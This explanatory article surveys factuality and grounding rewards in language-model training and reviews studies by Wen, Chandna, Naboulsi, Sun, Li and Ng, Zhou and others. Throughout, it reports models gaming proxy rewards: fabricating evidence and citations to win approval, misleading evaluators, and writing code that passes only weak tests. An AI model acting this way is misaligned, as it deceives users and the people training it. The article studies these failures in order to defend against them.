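# Factuality and grounding rewards as defenses against fabricated content in language model training

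## How training can reward answers that only look supported

Factuality and grounding rewards train language models by checking what a response claims. In the more common kind of training, a person or an AI judge picks the better of two responses, and the model learns to produce more responses like it. With a grounding reward, the judge checks the response against something outside it: a set of facts, a retrieved document, a cited passage, or the result of running a program. Developers use these rewards to reduce false statements, invented sources and code that fails.

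Factuality and grounding rewards are needed because a judge that sees only the text can't tell a real reference from a well-made fake. If both earn the same score, training doesn't favor the real one, and if the fake scores higher than an honest "I don't know", training favors making up a reference over admitting ignorance.

### From preferences to a training signal

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and so, token by token, to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*, written π(y | x) for the probability of response y given prompt x. Developers first train a base model to continue ordinary text. They usually then train it to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before optimizing it against a reward.

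In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the reward starts as a pile of comparisons. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices: it takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, R(x, y). A standard way to train it, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) set out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, is to minimize the Bradley–Terry loss:

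L = −E [ log σ( R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻) ) ]

Here y⁺ is the response that annotators preferred, y⁻ is the one they rejected, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the preferred response scores two points higher, σ gives 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If the two score the same, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, and the formula has no term for whether a response is true. The reward model learns whatever distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones. If annotators favor answers with references but never open the references, the model learns, among other things, to reward answers for having references.

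Online reinforcement learning puts this number to work. The policy writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer shifts the policy toward whatever scored well. The usual objective is to maximize

E [ R(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

where π₀ is the model at the start of this stage, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from π₀, and β sets the price of drifting. This KL penalty keeps the policy from collapsing into gibberish that happens to score well. It is a weak guard against falsehood, though. A fluent sentence with an invented study in it may already be quite probable under π₀, and then the penalty for producing it is close to nothing.

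Many recent training runs update the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response gets an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so.

If seven of eight responses admit uncertainty and score 0, while the eighth names a plausible but nonexistent study and scores 1, the eighth gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the others get about −0.4 each. The update then moves the policy toward inventing studies.

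### Style and content

That last case is an example of *reward hacking*. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for when a policy exploits loopholes in a proxy reward instead of solving the intended task. The true reward, which would measure success at that task, is often unavailable. Typically, the training score climbs while performance on the real goal stalls or falls.

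Some reward hacks exploit the style of a response, and others exploit its content. Suppose a user asks whether a certain herbal tea lowers blood pressure, which nobody has tested. One policy has learned to write long, tidy answers because they score well. It opens with "Great question! Let's look at this from several angles", continues through six headings, and admits at the end that no trial exists. Another policy answers, "Yes. A 2019 trial with 412 patients in Lyon found a drop of 11 points." The first answer is a stylistic exploit, which wastes the reader's time but leaves them correctly informed. The second is a *content-level exploit* that relies on *fabricated evidence*, since the trial it cites doesn't exist.

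A developer who suspects padding can compare answers of equal length, because length can be measured from the text. But nothing in the sentence about Lyon shows that it is fabricated, so someone has to search for the trial.

### Human evaluators and the missing story

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary RLHF leads a model to exploit errors in people's judgment as well as in the reward model. They distinguished whether an output is correct, whether a human evaluator with limited time approves it, and the training reward, which is an easily computed approximation of that approval.

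For question answering, they used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. They reduced the choices to two and had a policy built on Llama 2 7B pick one and argue for it. They tried two reward models, one trained on human verdicts about such arguments and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. For programming, they used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with about 34 tests each. They rewarded the programming policy for passing just the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with two or three simple tests of their own. The human judges were 35 readers from the freelance site Upwork and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they evaluated outputs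 from before and after training on 250 questions per dataset.

Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across the three set-ups while correctness barely moved, and the evaluators got worse at their job.

| Set-up in Wen and colleagues | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted as right, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
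| Question answering, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness does not explain the change.

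Part of the change in question answering came from fabricated evidence. On a question about open-access journals, the trained policy supported its choice with what looked like quotations from economic studies about billions of dollars in savings, and an evaluator agreed because of the statistics. The starting model also invented evidence, but evaluators often found it nonsensical or irrelevant, whereas they found the trained model's inventions convincing.

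*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* was for a while the natural demonstration of the claim in its title. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward model in the question-answering half never received the story. It scored only a question, two answers and an argument, so it could not distinguish a correct argument from a persuasive one. The policy received only a version of the story cut to fewer than 500 tokens. When they had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the full ones, it classified 86 to 88 percent of the examples as no longer containing enough to determine the answer. In their own runs of the original set-up, the trained policies chose a single letter, either A or B, in about 98 percent of answers.

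They rebuilt one of the three experiments, question answering with the general reward model. This time, both the policy and the reward model were given the full text of the story. The policy was the newer Llama 3.1, and it reasoned in writing before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 percent in the original experiment, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy.

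When Chandna and colleagues removed the story again but kept the newer model and the written reasoning, accuracy hovered near chance, as expected, but the old pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So the story accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, while something else in the new set-up, still unexplained, accounts for at least part of the disappearance of the hacking. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun training with the task-specific reward model or on programming, where they found milder truncation, affecting roughly a third of the problem statements. They do not dispute the general claim that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real evaluators cannot read everything either, though the 2024 paper had not mentioned this.

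The table's two question-answering rows are therefore poor estimates of how a well-built pipeline affects its evaluators, because the judge used in training had no access to the evidence. The programming reward at least came from running the code. Giving the judge the story would fix this, and would be about the simplest form of grounding reward.

### Fabricated citations before and after post-training

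Citations make a cleaner test than arguments about a story because a cited work either exists or does not. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compares two explanations for invented references. The first is that a model cannot recall real references, so it writes the most plausible-looking substitute. The second is that training has favored answers that look sourced, which selects for invention. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publicly filing his hypotheses, statistical models and rules for interpretation before he queried any model.

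The study uses 900 questions, 100 in each combination of three domains and three cells. The domains are US federal case law, academic literature (mostly computational and scientific fields) and medicine. The cells differ in what an honest answer would look like:

- *Known-real* questions ask for well-indexed works that a competent model should be able to name.
- *Obscure-but-real* questions ask for works that exist but have only 2 to 49 citations, so a model has probably not memorized them.
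- *Unanswerable* questions have no correct citation at all. Naboulsi searched four databases for near-matches of title and meaning to make sure that each item had no real counterpart.

A model that merely lacks knowledge is equally unable to answer obscure and unanswerable questions. One argument is that if the reward drives fabrication, fabrication should rise most steeply on the obscure questions.

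He put the questions to twelve open-weights checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in its training) from three families, Tülu 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and OLMo 2 at 13 billion. Each family had four stages: the base model, the version after SFT, the version after direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model), and the final release. He later added Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 72B. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts. One was the question alone, and the others added a request for at least two academic citations, a statement that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation, or a request for at least three substantive paragraphs with no mention of sources. The first twelve checkpoints produced 43,200 responses and 40,840 citations. A program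 looked up the citations in scholarly and legal databases, and an AI judge with web search examined those the program could not confirm. He counted a response as fabricating if at least one of its citations was fake.

The clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. When the prompt asked for citations instead of giving only the question, the modeled share of responses with a fabricated citation rose from 34.2 to 73.7 percent among post-trained checkpoints (all those after the base stage) and fell from 9.0 to 0.8 percent among base models. The two changes differ by 47.8 percentage points, and a gap appears in all three domains. On fifteen checkpoints, the gap is 41.5 points, and the post-trained rise is almost unchanged (35.2 to 74.9 percent).

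The fall in fabrication rates among base models is less reliable. Base models rarely cite anything. The OLMo 2 base model offered a citation in 5.3 percent of its responses, against 76 percent for the final release, so its low fabrication rate does not show that it is careful. The fabrication rate of the fourth base model, Qwen2.5 72B, rose from 47.8 to 71.7 percent, and Naboulsi says he does not know why.

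A request for citations also tends to produce a longer answer, with more room for mistakes. The prompt asking for several paragraphs tests whether length explains the fabrication. Post-trained models fabricated content in about 45 percent of their responses to that prompt, 28.4 points below the rate when asked for citations.

That gap depends partly on a correction to how citations were checked. The original procedure counted as real any citation that the database program had confirmed. Naboulsi checked 20 of those by hand and found that 8 were fabricated, so he had the judge recheck 6,852 of them. Without the correction, the gap is 12.6 points, still well above the 5-point threshold he had set beforehand.

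Fabrication also rose across the training stages. In the obscure-but-real condition, the modeled rate rose from 4.8 percent in base models to 56.7 percent in the final releases. On fifteen checkpoints, it rose from 8.1 to 44.8 percent.

To test whether a careless judge would encourage this, Naboulsi built a small preference model that used only four surface features: the number of citations, whether they follow a standard format, and how plausible their authors and venues look. He trained it on Tülu 3 responses and tested it on pairs from OLMo 2. It preferred the post-trained response over the base model's in 86 percent of pairs. Nearly all of that preference came from the number of citations. Among pairs with equal numbers, the figure was 51.6 percent, and most of those pairs were ties. So a reward that counts sources without opening them would favor models that fabricate more, but the study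 doesn't support the idea that convincing author names and journal titles cause the preference. Because Naboulsi's preference model is a stand-in, the study also doesn't show what the developers of Tülu 3 or OLMo 2 actually rewarded.

#### What did not hold up

Contrary to the study's central prediction about training, fabrication did not rise more steeply on obscure-but-real questions than on known-real ones. On twelve checkpoints, the odds ratio for the extra rise per stage was 1.09, indistinguishable from no effect (p = 0.36 after correction for multiple tests). This result alone was weak evidence, because the study had shrunk from 23 planned checkpoints to twelve and had only a 73 percent chance of detecting an effect of the registered size. With fifteen checkpoints, that chance rose to 83 percent and the odds ratio was 0.93. Under a rule fixed before the extra data were collected, this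 counts as evidence against the predicted pattern, although the chance of detection was still only 69 percent at the strictest threshold that could apply to the test.

The timing also fits poorly with the reward-hacking explanation. Relative to base models, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times higher after SFT and about 17 times higher both after DPO and in the final release. Most of the increase came before any preference optimization, during SFT, which trains models to imitate example answers and doesn't use a reward they could hack.

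A plainer explanation fits the same data. Post-trained models follow instructions. A model that complies with a request for two citations, and has no way to look anything up, will invent them as a by-product of being obliging. The paragraphs prompt rules out length as the explanation and leaves compliance standing. Some of the effect is also arithmetic: asking for citations produces more of them, and one fake is enough to mark a response as fabricating. Holding the number of citations fixed shrinks the odds ratio for the fifteen-checkpoint interaction from 6.75 to 2.28. (That adjustment probably removes too much, since the extra citations are themselves an effect of the prompt.)

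The measurements are rough. Naboulsi labeled all the validation data himself, with no second annotator. On a hand-labeled sample, the judge detected 78 percent of the fabrications, and roughly a fifth of its fabrication verdicts were wrong. Partway through the run, the judge also became stricter for reasons he could not establish. The share of citations it labeled fabricated rose from 37 to 49 percent on comparable material and stayed there. He found no sign that the shift favored one training stage over another, so the differences between stages are more trustworthy than the absolute rates. The study includes no closed commercial models.

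In a side experiment on Tülu 3 8B, a simple classifier used the model's internal activations to separate fabricated from real citations on questions it had not seen, with an AUROC of 0.89 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance at the same task. The activations therefore contain some trace of fabrication, but this is far from showing that the model knows a citation is fake.

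His answer to the question in the title is "possibly, but not proven". That seems right, and if anything the SFT result and the failed prediction favor "not proven". A causal test would have to change the reward during training and measure the effect on citations. Whatever led these models to invent sources, a reward that counts citations without checking them does not penalize the invented ones.

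### The general form of a grounding reward

A grounding reward changes what the score depends on. Liu and colleagues define a reward model as a function of the problem, the response and optional context, such as a reference answer or an external knowledge base. A grounding reward makes that context compulsory:

R(x, y) = S( V(y, E) )

The response is y. E is the *evidence*, which comes from outside the response or from running it. V is the *verifier*, a program or model that compares y with E and returns verdicts, perhaps one for each claim in y. S is the rule that turns verdicts into a score, such as the share of claims that pass, or 1 if everything passes and 0 otherwise. Because V checks claims against E, the claim about the trial in Lyon fails if V finds no such trial. An answer admitting that nobody has tested the tea may then score higher, provided S does not penalize admitting ignorance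 as much as being wrong.

There are four kinds of evidence. One is facts that developers supply in advance, as Chandna and colleagues did when they restored the story to the reward model's input. This suits questions whose answers are already recorded.

For open-ended questions, a search system can retrieve documents relevant to each claim after the policy has written its response, but the check then depends on what the search can reach. In the citation study, the judge could not access some medical papers because they were behind paywalls. The academic databases also do not cover US case law, so a case's absence from them was not evidence that it was invented.

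When a response includes citations, the verifier can open the cited passage. It must check both that the source exists and that it supports the claim. Naboulsi measured only existence, because his judge could not mark a real source as irrelevant. A reward built the same way would pass every *misgrounded citation*, which cites a real work that does not support the claim.

For code, a verifier can run the program against tests and record which ones pass, so a persuasive tone has little effect on the reward. The policy can still exploit tests that check too little. Wen and colleagues used a grounding reward of this kind for programming, with two easy tests in place of about 34, and the trained policy wrote incorrect programs that passed every test the human evaluators thought to try. Wang and colleagues list verifiers that accept incomplete solutions or superficial patterns among the common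 sources of reward hacking. Adding a verifier therefore shifts the opportunity for reward hacking from what the judge cannot see to what the verifier wrongly accepts.

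## Reward models that are shown the facts

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) introduced Fact-RLHF, a method that supplies the reward model with facts, in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. They used it to train a version of LLaVA, an open model that connects an image encoder to a language model, to answer questions about photographs. LLaVA often described things that were not in the picture. For example, when a user asked whether the jam on a slice of bread was strawberry, it answered yes, though the bread had no jam.

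In early experiments, ordinary RLHF did not reliably discourage fabricated answers about images. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned network as the policy and had the same trouble with images, so it sometimes missed an invented object. Fact-RLHF adds text about the image to the reward model's input.

### How Fact-RLHF computes the reward

Sun and colleagues began with 10,000 pairs of responses. Crowdworkers picked the response with fewer hallucinations (false claims about the image) and considered helpfulness only when the two tied. The reward model learns from these choices with the Bradley–Terry loss. The plain and augmented versions use the same comparisons but receive different inputs:

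| Plain reward model | Augmented reward model |
|---|---|
| Image | Image |
| (nothing) | Five captions of the image, or three annotated rationales |
| User's question | User's question |
| Response | Response |
| Output: one score | Output: one score |

The captions come from COCO, a collection of photographs with human-written descriptions. The rationales come from A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about images with explanations of the right answers. The reward model receives this text both when it learns from the comparisons and when it scores the policy's responses. The policy never receives the text and has to rely on the image.

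During reinforcement learning, two hand-written terms join the learned score r:

R = r(image, facts, question, response) + C + ℓ · (tokens / 896)

C applies only to questions with a known answer, and is 2 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. The length coefficient ℓ is −10 for general questions and −40 for requests to describe an image in detail, so a 224-token reply loses 2.5 points on a general question and 10 on an image description. For complex reasoning questions, ℓ is +2.5, which slightly rewards length. An unfinished response loses a further 8 points.

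### What the ablation supports

Sun and colleagues ran an ablation, which compares versions of a method with parts removed. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy in several ways and tested it on four benchmarks. The table below omits MMBench, a multiple-choice test of general visual ability. MMHal-Bench, which they built, scores answers from 0 to 6 for hallucination and informativeness. LLaVA-Bench rates general answer quality relative to GPT-4, and POPE consists of questions about whether particular objects appear in an image.

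| Training of the 7B policy | Reward model | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | none | 1.8 | 86.3 | 82.7 |
| Plain RLHF | 7B | 1.8 | 87.8 | 82.7 |
| Plain RLHF | 13B | 1.8 | 93.4 | 82.7 |
| Fact-RLHF | 13B | 2.1 | 94.1 | 81.5 |

Most of the gain on LLaVA-Bench came from plain RLHF with a larger reward model. Adding the captions and penalties raised the LLaVA-Bench score by another 0.7 points and improved the hallucination score from 1.8 to 2.1, but lowered the POPE score by 1.2 points. Sun and colleagues attribute plain RLHF's flat hallucination score to the policy gaining reward by writing longer answers. Fact-RLHF penalizes length directly, and no run used the captions without the penalties, so the ablation can't show how much of the improvement came from the captions.

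MMHal-Bench is also a small and rather odd benchmark. It has 96 questions, which Sun and colleagues chose because an earlier LLaVA model hallucinated on them. A text-only version of GPT-4 grades each answer by comparing it with a list of objects in the image and a human-written answer. In a check on two models, its judgments of whether an answer contained a hallucination matched people's in 94 percent of cases.

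The score reflects both how informative an answer is and whether it contains a hallucination. An answer with a hallucination earns 0 to 2, depending on how informative it is, and an answer without one earns 3 to 6. Between supervised fine-tuning and Fact-RLHF, the 7B model's average score rose from 1.76 to 2.05, but the share of its answers with a hallucination went from 67 to 68 percent, a difference of about one question. The 13B model's average score also rose, from 2.43 to 2.53, while its share of hallucinated answers went from 55 to 57 percent. So after Fact-RLHF, both models wrote more informative answers but hallucinated about as often as before.

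An uninformative answer with no false claim earns 3, so a model that answered every question with "I can't tell from this image" would average higher than any model Sun and colleagues tested. They warn that short or evasive answers can score well and recommend using LLaVA-Bench alongside this benchmark.

### What the captions leave out

One of the worked examples in the grading instructions for MMHal-Bench concerns a photograph of a dog under a yellow umbrella on a beach. A rope lies to the right, and no water is visible. Suppose that all five captions say roughly "a dog lying under a yellow umbrella on the beach", and that the policy makes three claims:

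| Claim in the response | True? | What the captions contain |
|---|---|---|
| The umbrella is red. | No | A contradiction |
| The dog is near the water. | No | Nothing about water |
| A rope lies to the right. | Yes | Nothing about a rope |

The captions help the reward model judge the umbrella, but they mention neither the water nor the rope, so they can't show that only the water is invented. Water is also plausible at a beach. If the reward model doesn't penalize details missing from the captions, the policy can keep inventing water. If it does, the policy loses reward for mentioning the rope and learns to describe only what a captioner would mention. The reward model can still use the image, but the captions were added because it did that poorly.

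The second problem may appear in the POPE results. After Fact-RLHF, the 7B model answered "yes" to 41.8 percent of questions about whether an object was present, down from 47.1 percent after supervised fine-tuning. Losing reward for mentioning uncaptioned objects would likely lower this rate, though other parts of the training could also have caused the drop.

The first problem appears in an example that Sun and colleagues present as a success. Asked where a photograph was taken, a human inferred that it was an airport in Houston from a sign reading "Welcome to Houston, Texas". The trained model answered that it was George Bush Intercontinental Airport and that the sign gave the airport's name. Houston has two major airports, and nothing in the human answer identifies which one this is.

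### Checking each sentence of the reasoning

For text, the supplied facts can be passages from an encyclopedia, and the judge can check individual sentences against them. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, developed such a reward for models that reason in writing before they answer. Training for these models often rewards only the final answer, so it does not penalize false statements that lead to a correct one. Li and Ng examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and its reasoning-trained successor, DeepSeek-R1, did not. Most of DeepSeek-R1's errors came from incorrect reasoning steps.

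Their method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), splits the reasoning into N sentences. A verifier model, HHEM-2.1, compares each one with Wikipedia passages that come with the question. Sentence j gets a score sⱼ of +1 if the passages entail it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 otherwise. The reward for the whole response is

R = answer + (s₁ + … + s_N) / N

where "answer" is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if not. GRPO then turns R into an advantage A, which it would ordinarily apply to every token in the response. FSPO changes the sign where the evidence calls for it. Tokens in an entailed sentence get |A|, tokens in a contradicted sentence get −|A|, and all others keep A.

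Suppose a response reaches the right answer in four sentences. The passages entail two of them, contradict one and do not address the other. The response's reward is 1 + (2 − 1)/4 = 1.25. If that gives an advantage of 0.8, the update makes the contradicted sentence less probable and the other three more probable. An entailed sentence would become more probable even in a response with a negative advantage.

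Because of the score of 0, harmless phrases such as "Wait" and true details that the passages omit don't count as errors. Neither do fabricated claims that the passages don't address. If the unaddressed sentence in the example cites a nonexistent study, the update reinforces that sentence along with the rest of the response.

Li and Ng trained on 2,000 factual questions with passages and about 8,000 mathematics problems without passages. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers on TruthfulQA and on HalluQA, a Chinese test. For HaluEval-QA, it gives the percentage of times the model picked the correct answer from two options.

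| Model, before → after FSPO | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 |

The HaluEval-QA gains probably overstate the change in factual knowledge. Guessing between two answers should give about 50 percent, so a starting score of 37 or 38 suggests that the model often failed at the task's format, which any reinforcement learning on question answering might partly fix. However, Li and Ng also compared FSPO with ordinary GRPO on the same data, and with GRPO that used the combined reward but left the token advantages unchanged. FSPO scored higher than both on HaluEval-QA and on a mathematics test, so changing the signs of the token advantages appears to add something beyond the extra reward.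 They ran this comparison only on the Qwen base model. Accuracy on HaluEval-QA improved with up to 2,000 factual training questions but was mediocre with 4,000 or 8,000.

### Adding verification to a preference score

Many prompts come with neither captions nor passages, and users care about more than accuracy. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, kept an ordinary preference model and added separate checks to its score:

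r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · aᵢ(x, y)

Here r_RM is the preference score, each aᵢ is the result from one *verification agent* (a language model with a fixed checking procedure), and λ and wᵢ are weights. A router, also a language model, chooses which agents to run based on the prompt. Peng and colleagues built one agent that checks factuality and another that checks explicit instructions, such as length limits, by writing a short program and running it on the response. The researchers set all the weights to 1.

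The factuality agent lists the factual differences between two responses, writes queries about those differences, gathers evidence, and scores each response. This takes less searching than checking every claim, but the agent never checks a false statement that appears in both responses. Because the factuality score is added to other scores, a large enough advantage in style can also outweigh a failed fact check.

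Peng and colleagues' base preference model, ArmoRM, picked the better response in only 34.6 percent of pairs on the hard setting of RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes pairs with factual errors. Chance would give 50 percent. Adding the agents, which ran on GPT-4o mini, raised accuracy to 60.2 percent. The procedure mattered more than having a second model. When they had GPT-4o mini score responses for factuality in a single step, accuracy across RM-Bench fell from 73.1 to 54.0 percent.

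By default, the agent uses what its language model remembers as evidence. Giving it Google search instead lowered accuracy on JudgeBench, a benchmark of knowledge questions, from 68.2 to 60.7 percent. Peng and colleagues suspect that the search results contained irrelevant material. But memory is unlikely to work well for checking obscure claims, because the verifier probably has the same gaps as the policy.

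To test the scores in training, a 7B model generated eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and DPO trained it to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest. When ArmoRM chose the pairs, accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA fell from 54.8 to 51.6 percent. When the agents chose them, this time running on small open models, accuracy rose to 55.3 percent. Verification thus prevented a loss of about three points and added a gain of half a point. Because the training used a fixed set of pairs, it doesn't show whether the combined reward would remain reliable if a policy were continually optimized against it.

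### Effects on reward hacking

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a model against a judge that had no reference answer. Qwen3 4B answered grade-school math problems, judged its own answers, and trained on pairs of accepted and rejected ones. After two rounds, the share of answers it accepted had risen from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed near 20 percent. In a control run, Zhou replaced the judge's verdict with an exact comparison to the known answer. The gap between approval and accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points.

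These figures come from a setting in which Zhou suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep accuracy low. When the model could write out its reasoning, it started at 84 percent accuracy, and the gap after training was 9 points.

When nobody has written a reference answer, the judge can sometimes produce one. Zhou's judge still accepted 71.9 percent of the trained policy's wrong answers when told to recompute the answer. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing cut this to 1.2 percent, even though it could see the policy's answer. Zhou then trained with a stricter version, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This method works only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, writing an answer first made a 1.7B judge slightly easier to fool. The method also requires short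 answers that a program can match, which excludes most prose.

References help less when they are only examples of good responses. *Echo-N1* (2025) describes training for empathetic conversation, where no answer is uniquely correct. Reward hacking began after about 3,000 samples when the reward was a preference model's raw score, and after about 4,000 when it was the predicted probability of beating a fixed, highly rated response. The reference may not explain all of this delay, because a probability, unlike a raw score, cannot grow without limit.

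In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared a judge with and without the correct answer in its prompt. They trained 7B and 8B models on short factual questions, with a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". The "true reward" below scores answers to new questions on the same scale, but by whether they are actually correct, with 100 as the maximum. The last column shows how often the trained model refused to name capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, when it had known them before training.

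| Reward for Llama 3.1 8B | True reward | Known capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 80.7 | n/a |
| Judge without reference, default threshold | 81.7 | 0% |
| Judge without reference, strict threshold | 69.0 | 98% |
| Judge with reference | 85.9 | 0% |

At its default threshold, the judge without a reference accepted many wrong answers, and the policy learned to answer everything. Raising the threshold made the judge reject correct answers too, including 11 of the 12 correct training answers about former states, and the policy stopped answering such questions. With the reference, the judge could reject wrong answers without rejecting correct ones. The judge with the reference also did better than literal matching against an answer key. On NQ-open, a dataset of real search questions, matching rejected 37 to 39 percent of correct answers because they were worded differently from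 the key. Llama scored 61.1 before training, 59.8 after training with the answer key, and 65.1 after training with the judge that saw the reference.

The models carried over very little of the reference's content to new questions. After training with the informed judge, about 1.9% of answers changed from wrong to right and 1.1% from right to wrong. The trained models were also not clearly better at choosing which questions to answer than untrained models that sampled 32 answers and abstained when the samples disagreed. In these experiments, showing the judge the reference mainly kept the models from learning bad habits during training.

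## Checking a response claim by claim

A judge can compare a short answer with a single reference. A biography may contain forty statements, some true and some false, and usually nobody has written a reference for it. Rewards for longer answers therefore often borrow a pipeline that researchers built for evaluation. The pipeline splits a response into *atomic claims*, short statements that each carry one fact, and looks for evidence about each of them. *Factual precision* is the share of claims that the evidence supports:

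precision = F / T

where F is the number of supported claims and T is the number of claims checked.

### One biography, step by step

Suppose a policy writes this about an invented chemist: "Elsa Brandt is a Swiss chemist. She was born in Basel in 1951 and taught at ETH Zurich. In 1994 she won the Keller Prize. Her career is a lighthouse for young scientists."

A language model splits the text into seven claims and replaces "she" with the name, so that each claim makes sense alone. It discards the claim about the lighthouse, because no document could prove or disprove it. For each of the other six claims, the pipeline sends a query to a search engine or an index of Wikipedia, and a language model reads the results and judges the claim.

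| Claim | What the search returns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elsa Brandt is Swiss. | "the Swiss chemist Elsa Brandt" | Supported |
| Elsa Brandt is a chemist. | The same passage | Supported |
| Elsa Brandt was born in Basel. | "born in Basel in 1953" | Supported |
| Elsa Brandt was born in 1951. | The same passage | Unsupported (contradicted) |
| Elsa Brandt taught at ETH Zurich. | An old course list with her name | Supported |
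| Elsa Brandt won the Keller Prize in 1994. | Pages about the prize that don't list its winners | Unsupported (no evidence) |

F is 4 and T is 6, so precision is 4/6, or 0.67. If the pipeline had kept the lighthouse claim and found no support for it, precision would be 4/7, or 0.57, for the same text.

Precision doesn't measure how much a response tells the reader, so the single sentence "Elsa Brandt is a Swiss chemist" would score 1. Some versions therefore add a recall term, R = min(F/K, 1), where K is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. They combine it with precision, P, as F1@K = 2PR/(P + R). If K is 10, the full biography has a recall of 0.4, and its F1@K is 0.50, compared with 0.33 for the single sentence.

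### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and had freelancers check every claim against English Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5 percent of the claims in a biography from InstructGPT, 58.3 percent from ChatGPT and 71.5 percent from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. These scores are now mainly of historical interest. When two freelancers labeled the same biography, they agreed on 88 to 96 percent of claims, depending on the system. Checking cost $4 per biography, too much for routine use, so the researchers also built an automatic version. For each claim, it retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and asks a language model whether the claim is true.

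The best automatic versions came within two percentage points of the human score for each system, averaged over many biographies. One version, built on a 7B LLaMA model, estimated ChatGPT's score at 58.7 percent, almost exactly the human figure, but its F1 for identifying individual unsupported claims was only 70.5 out of 100. Its average was accurate because its mistakes in the two directions canceled out. Using ChatGPT as the checker raised that F1 to 80.2 but overestimated the average score by 6.8 points, because most of its mistakes were unsupported claims marked as supported. Canceling errors do little harm to a ranking of models, but a training reward scores one response at a time, so a wrong verdict changes which responses the policy learns from.

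SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), from 2024, replaced the Wikipedia page with Google searches and introduced F1@K. It also added steps to rewrite vague references and remove irrelevant claims. The original SAFE ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to the benchmark paper *HalluLens* (2025). Results in that paper also show how much F1@K depends on K. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 when K was 64 and 66.4 when K was 178.

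In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that SAFE was slow and had been validated narrowly. Processing 100 claims one after another with GPT-4 took 35 minutes, and the instructions for the two extra steps alone cost about $1.70. SAFE's developers had compared it with human labels only on FActScore's biographies.

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state that an outside source could confirm. Its extractor reads up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can resolve pronouns without a separate rewriting step. Each claim serves as the search query, and the checker reads the titles and snippets of up to ten results. The extractor found 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence in short stories and 2.31 in continuations of nonfiction books.

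Three annotators compared the claims that SAFE and VeriScore extracted from 120 texts, and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. However, Song and colleagues had asked them to favor lists with little unverifiable content, the kind VeriScore was designed to produce, and had left out SAFE's relevance check to save time. For the verdicts on claims, a small open model trained to imitate GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.84 against human labels. Using open models also avoids the fee for running VeriScore on closed ones, which was $1,038 for 400 responses.

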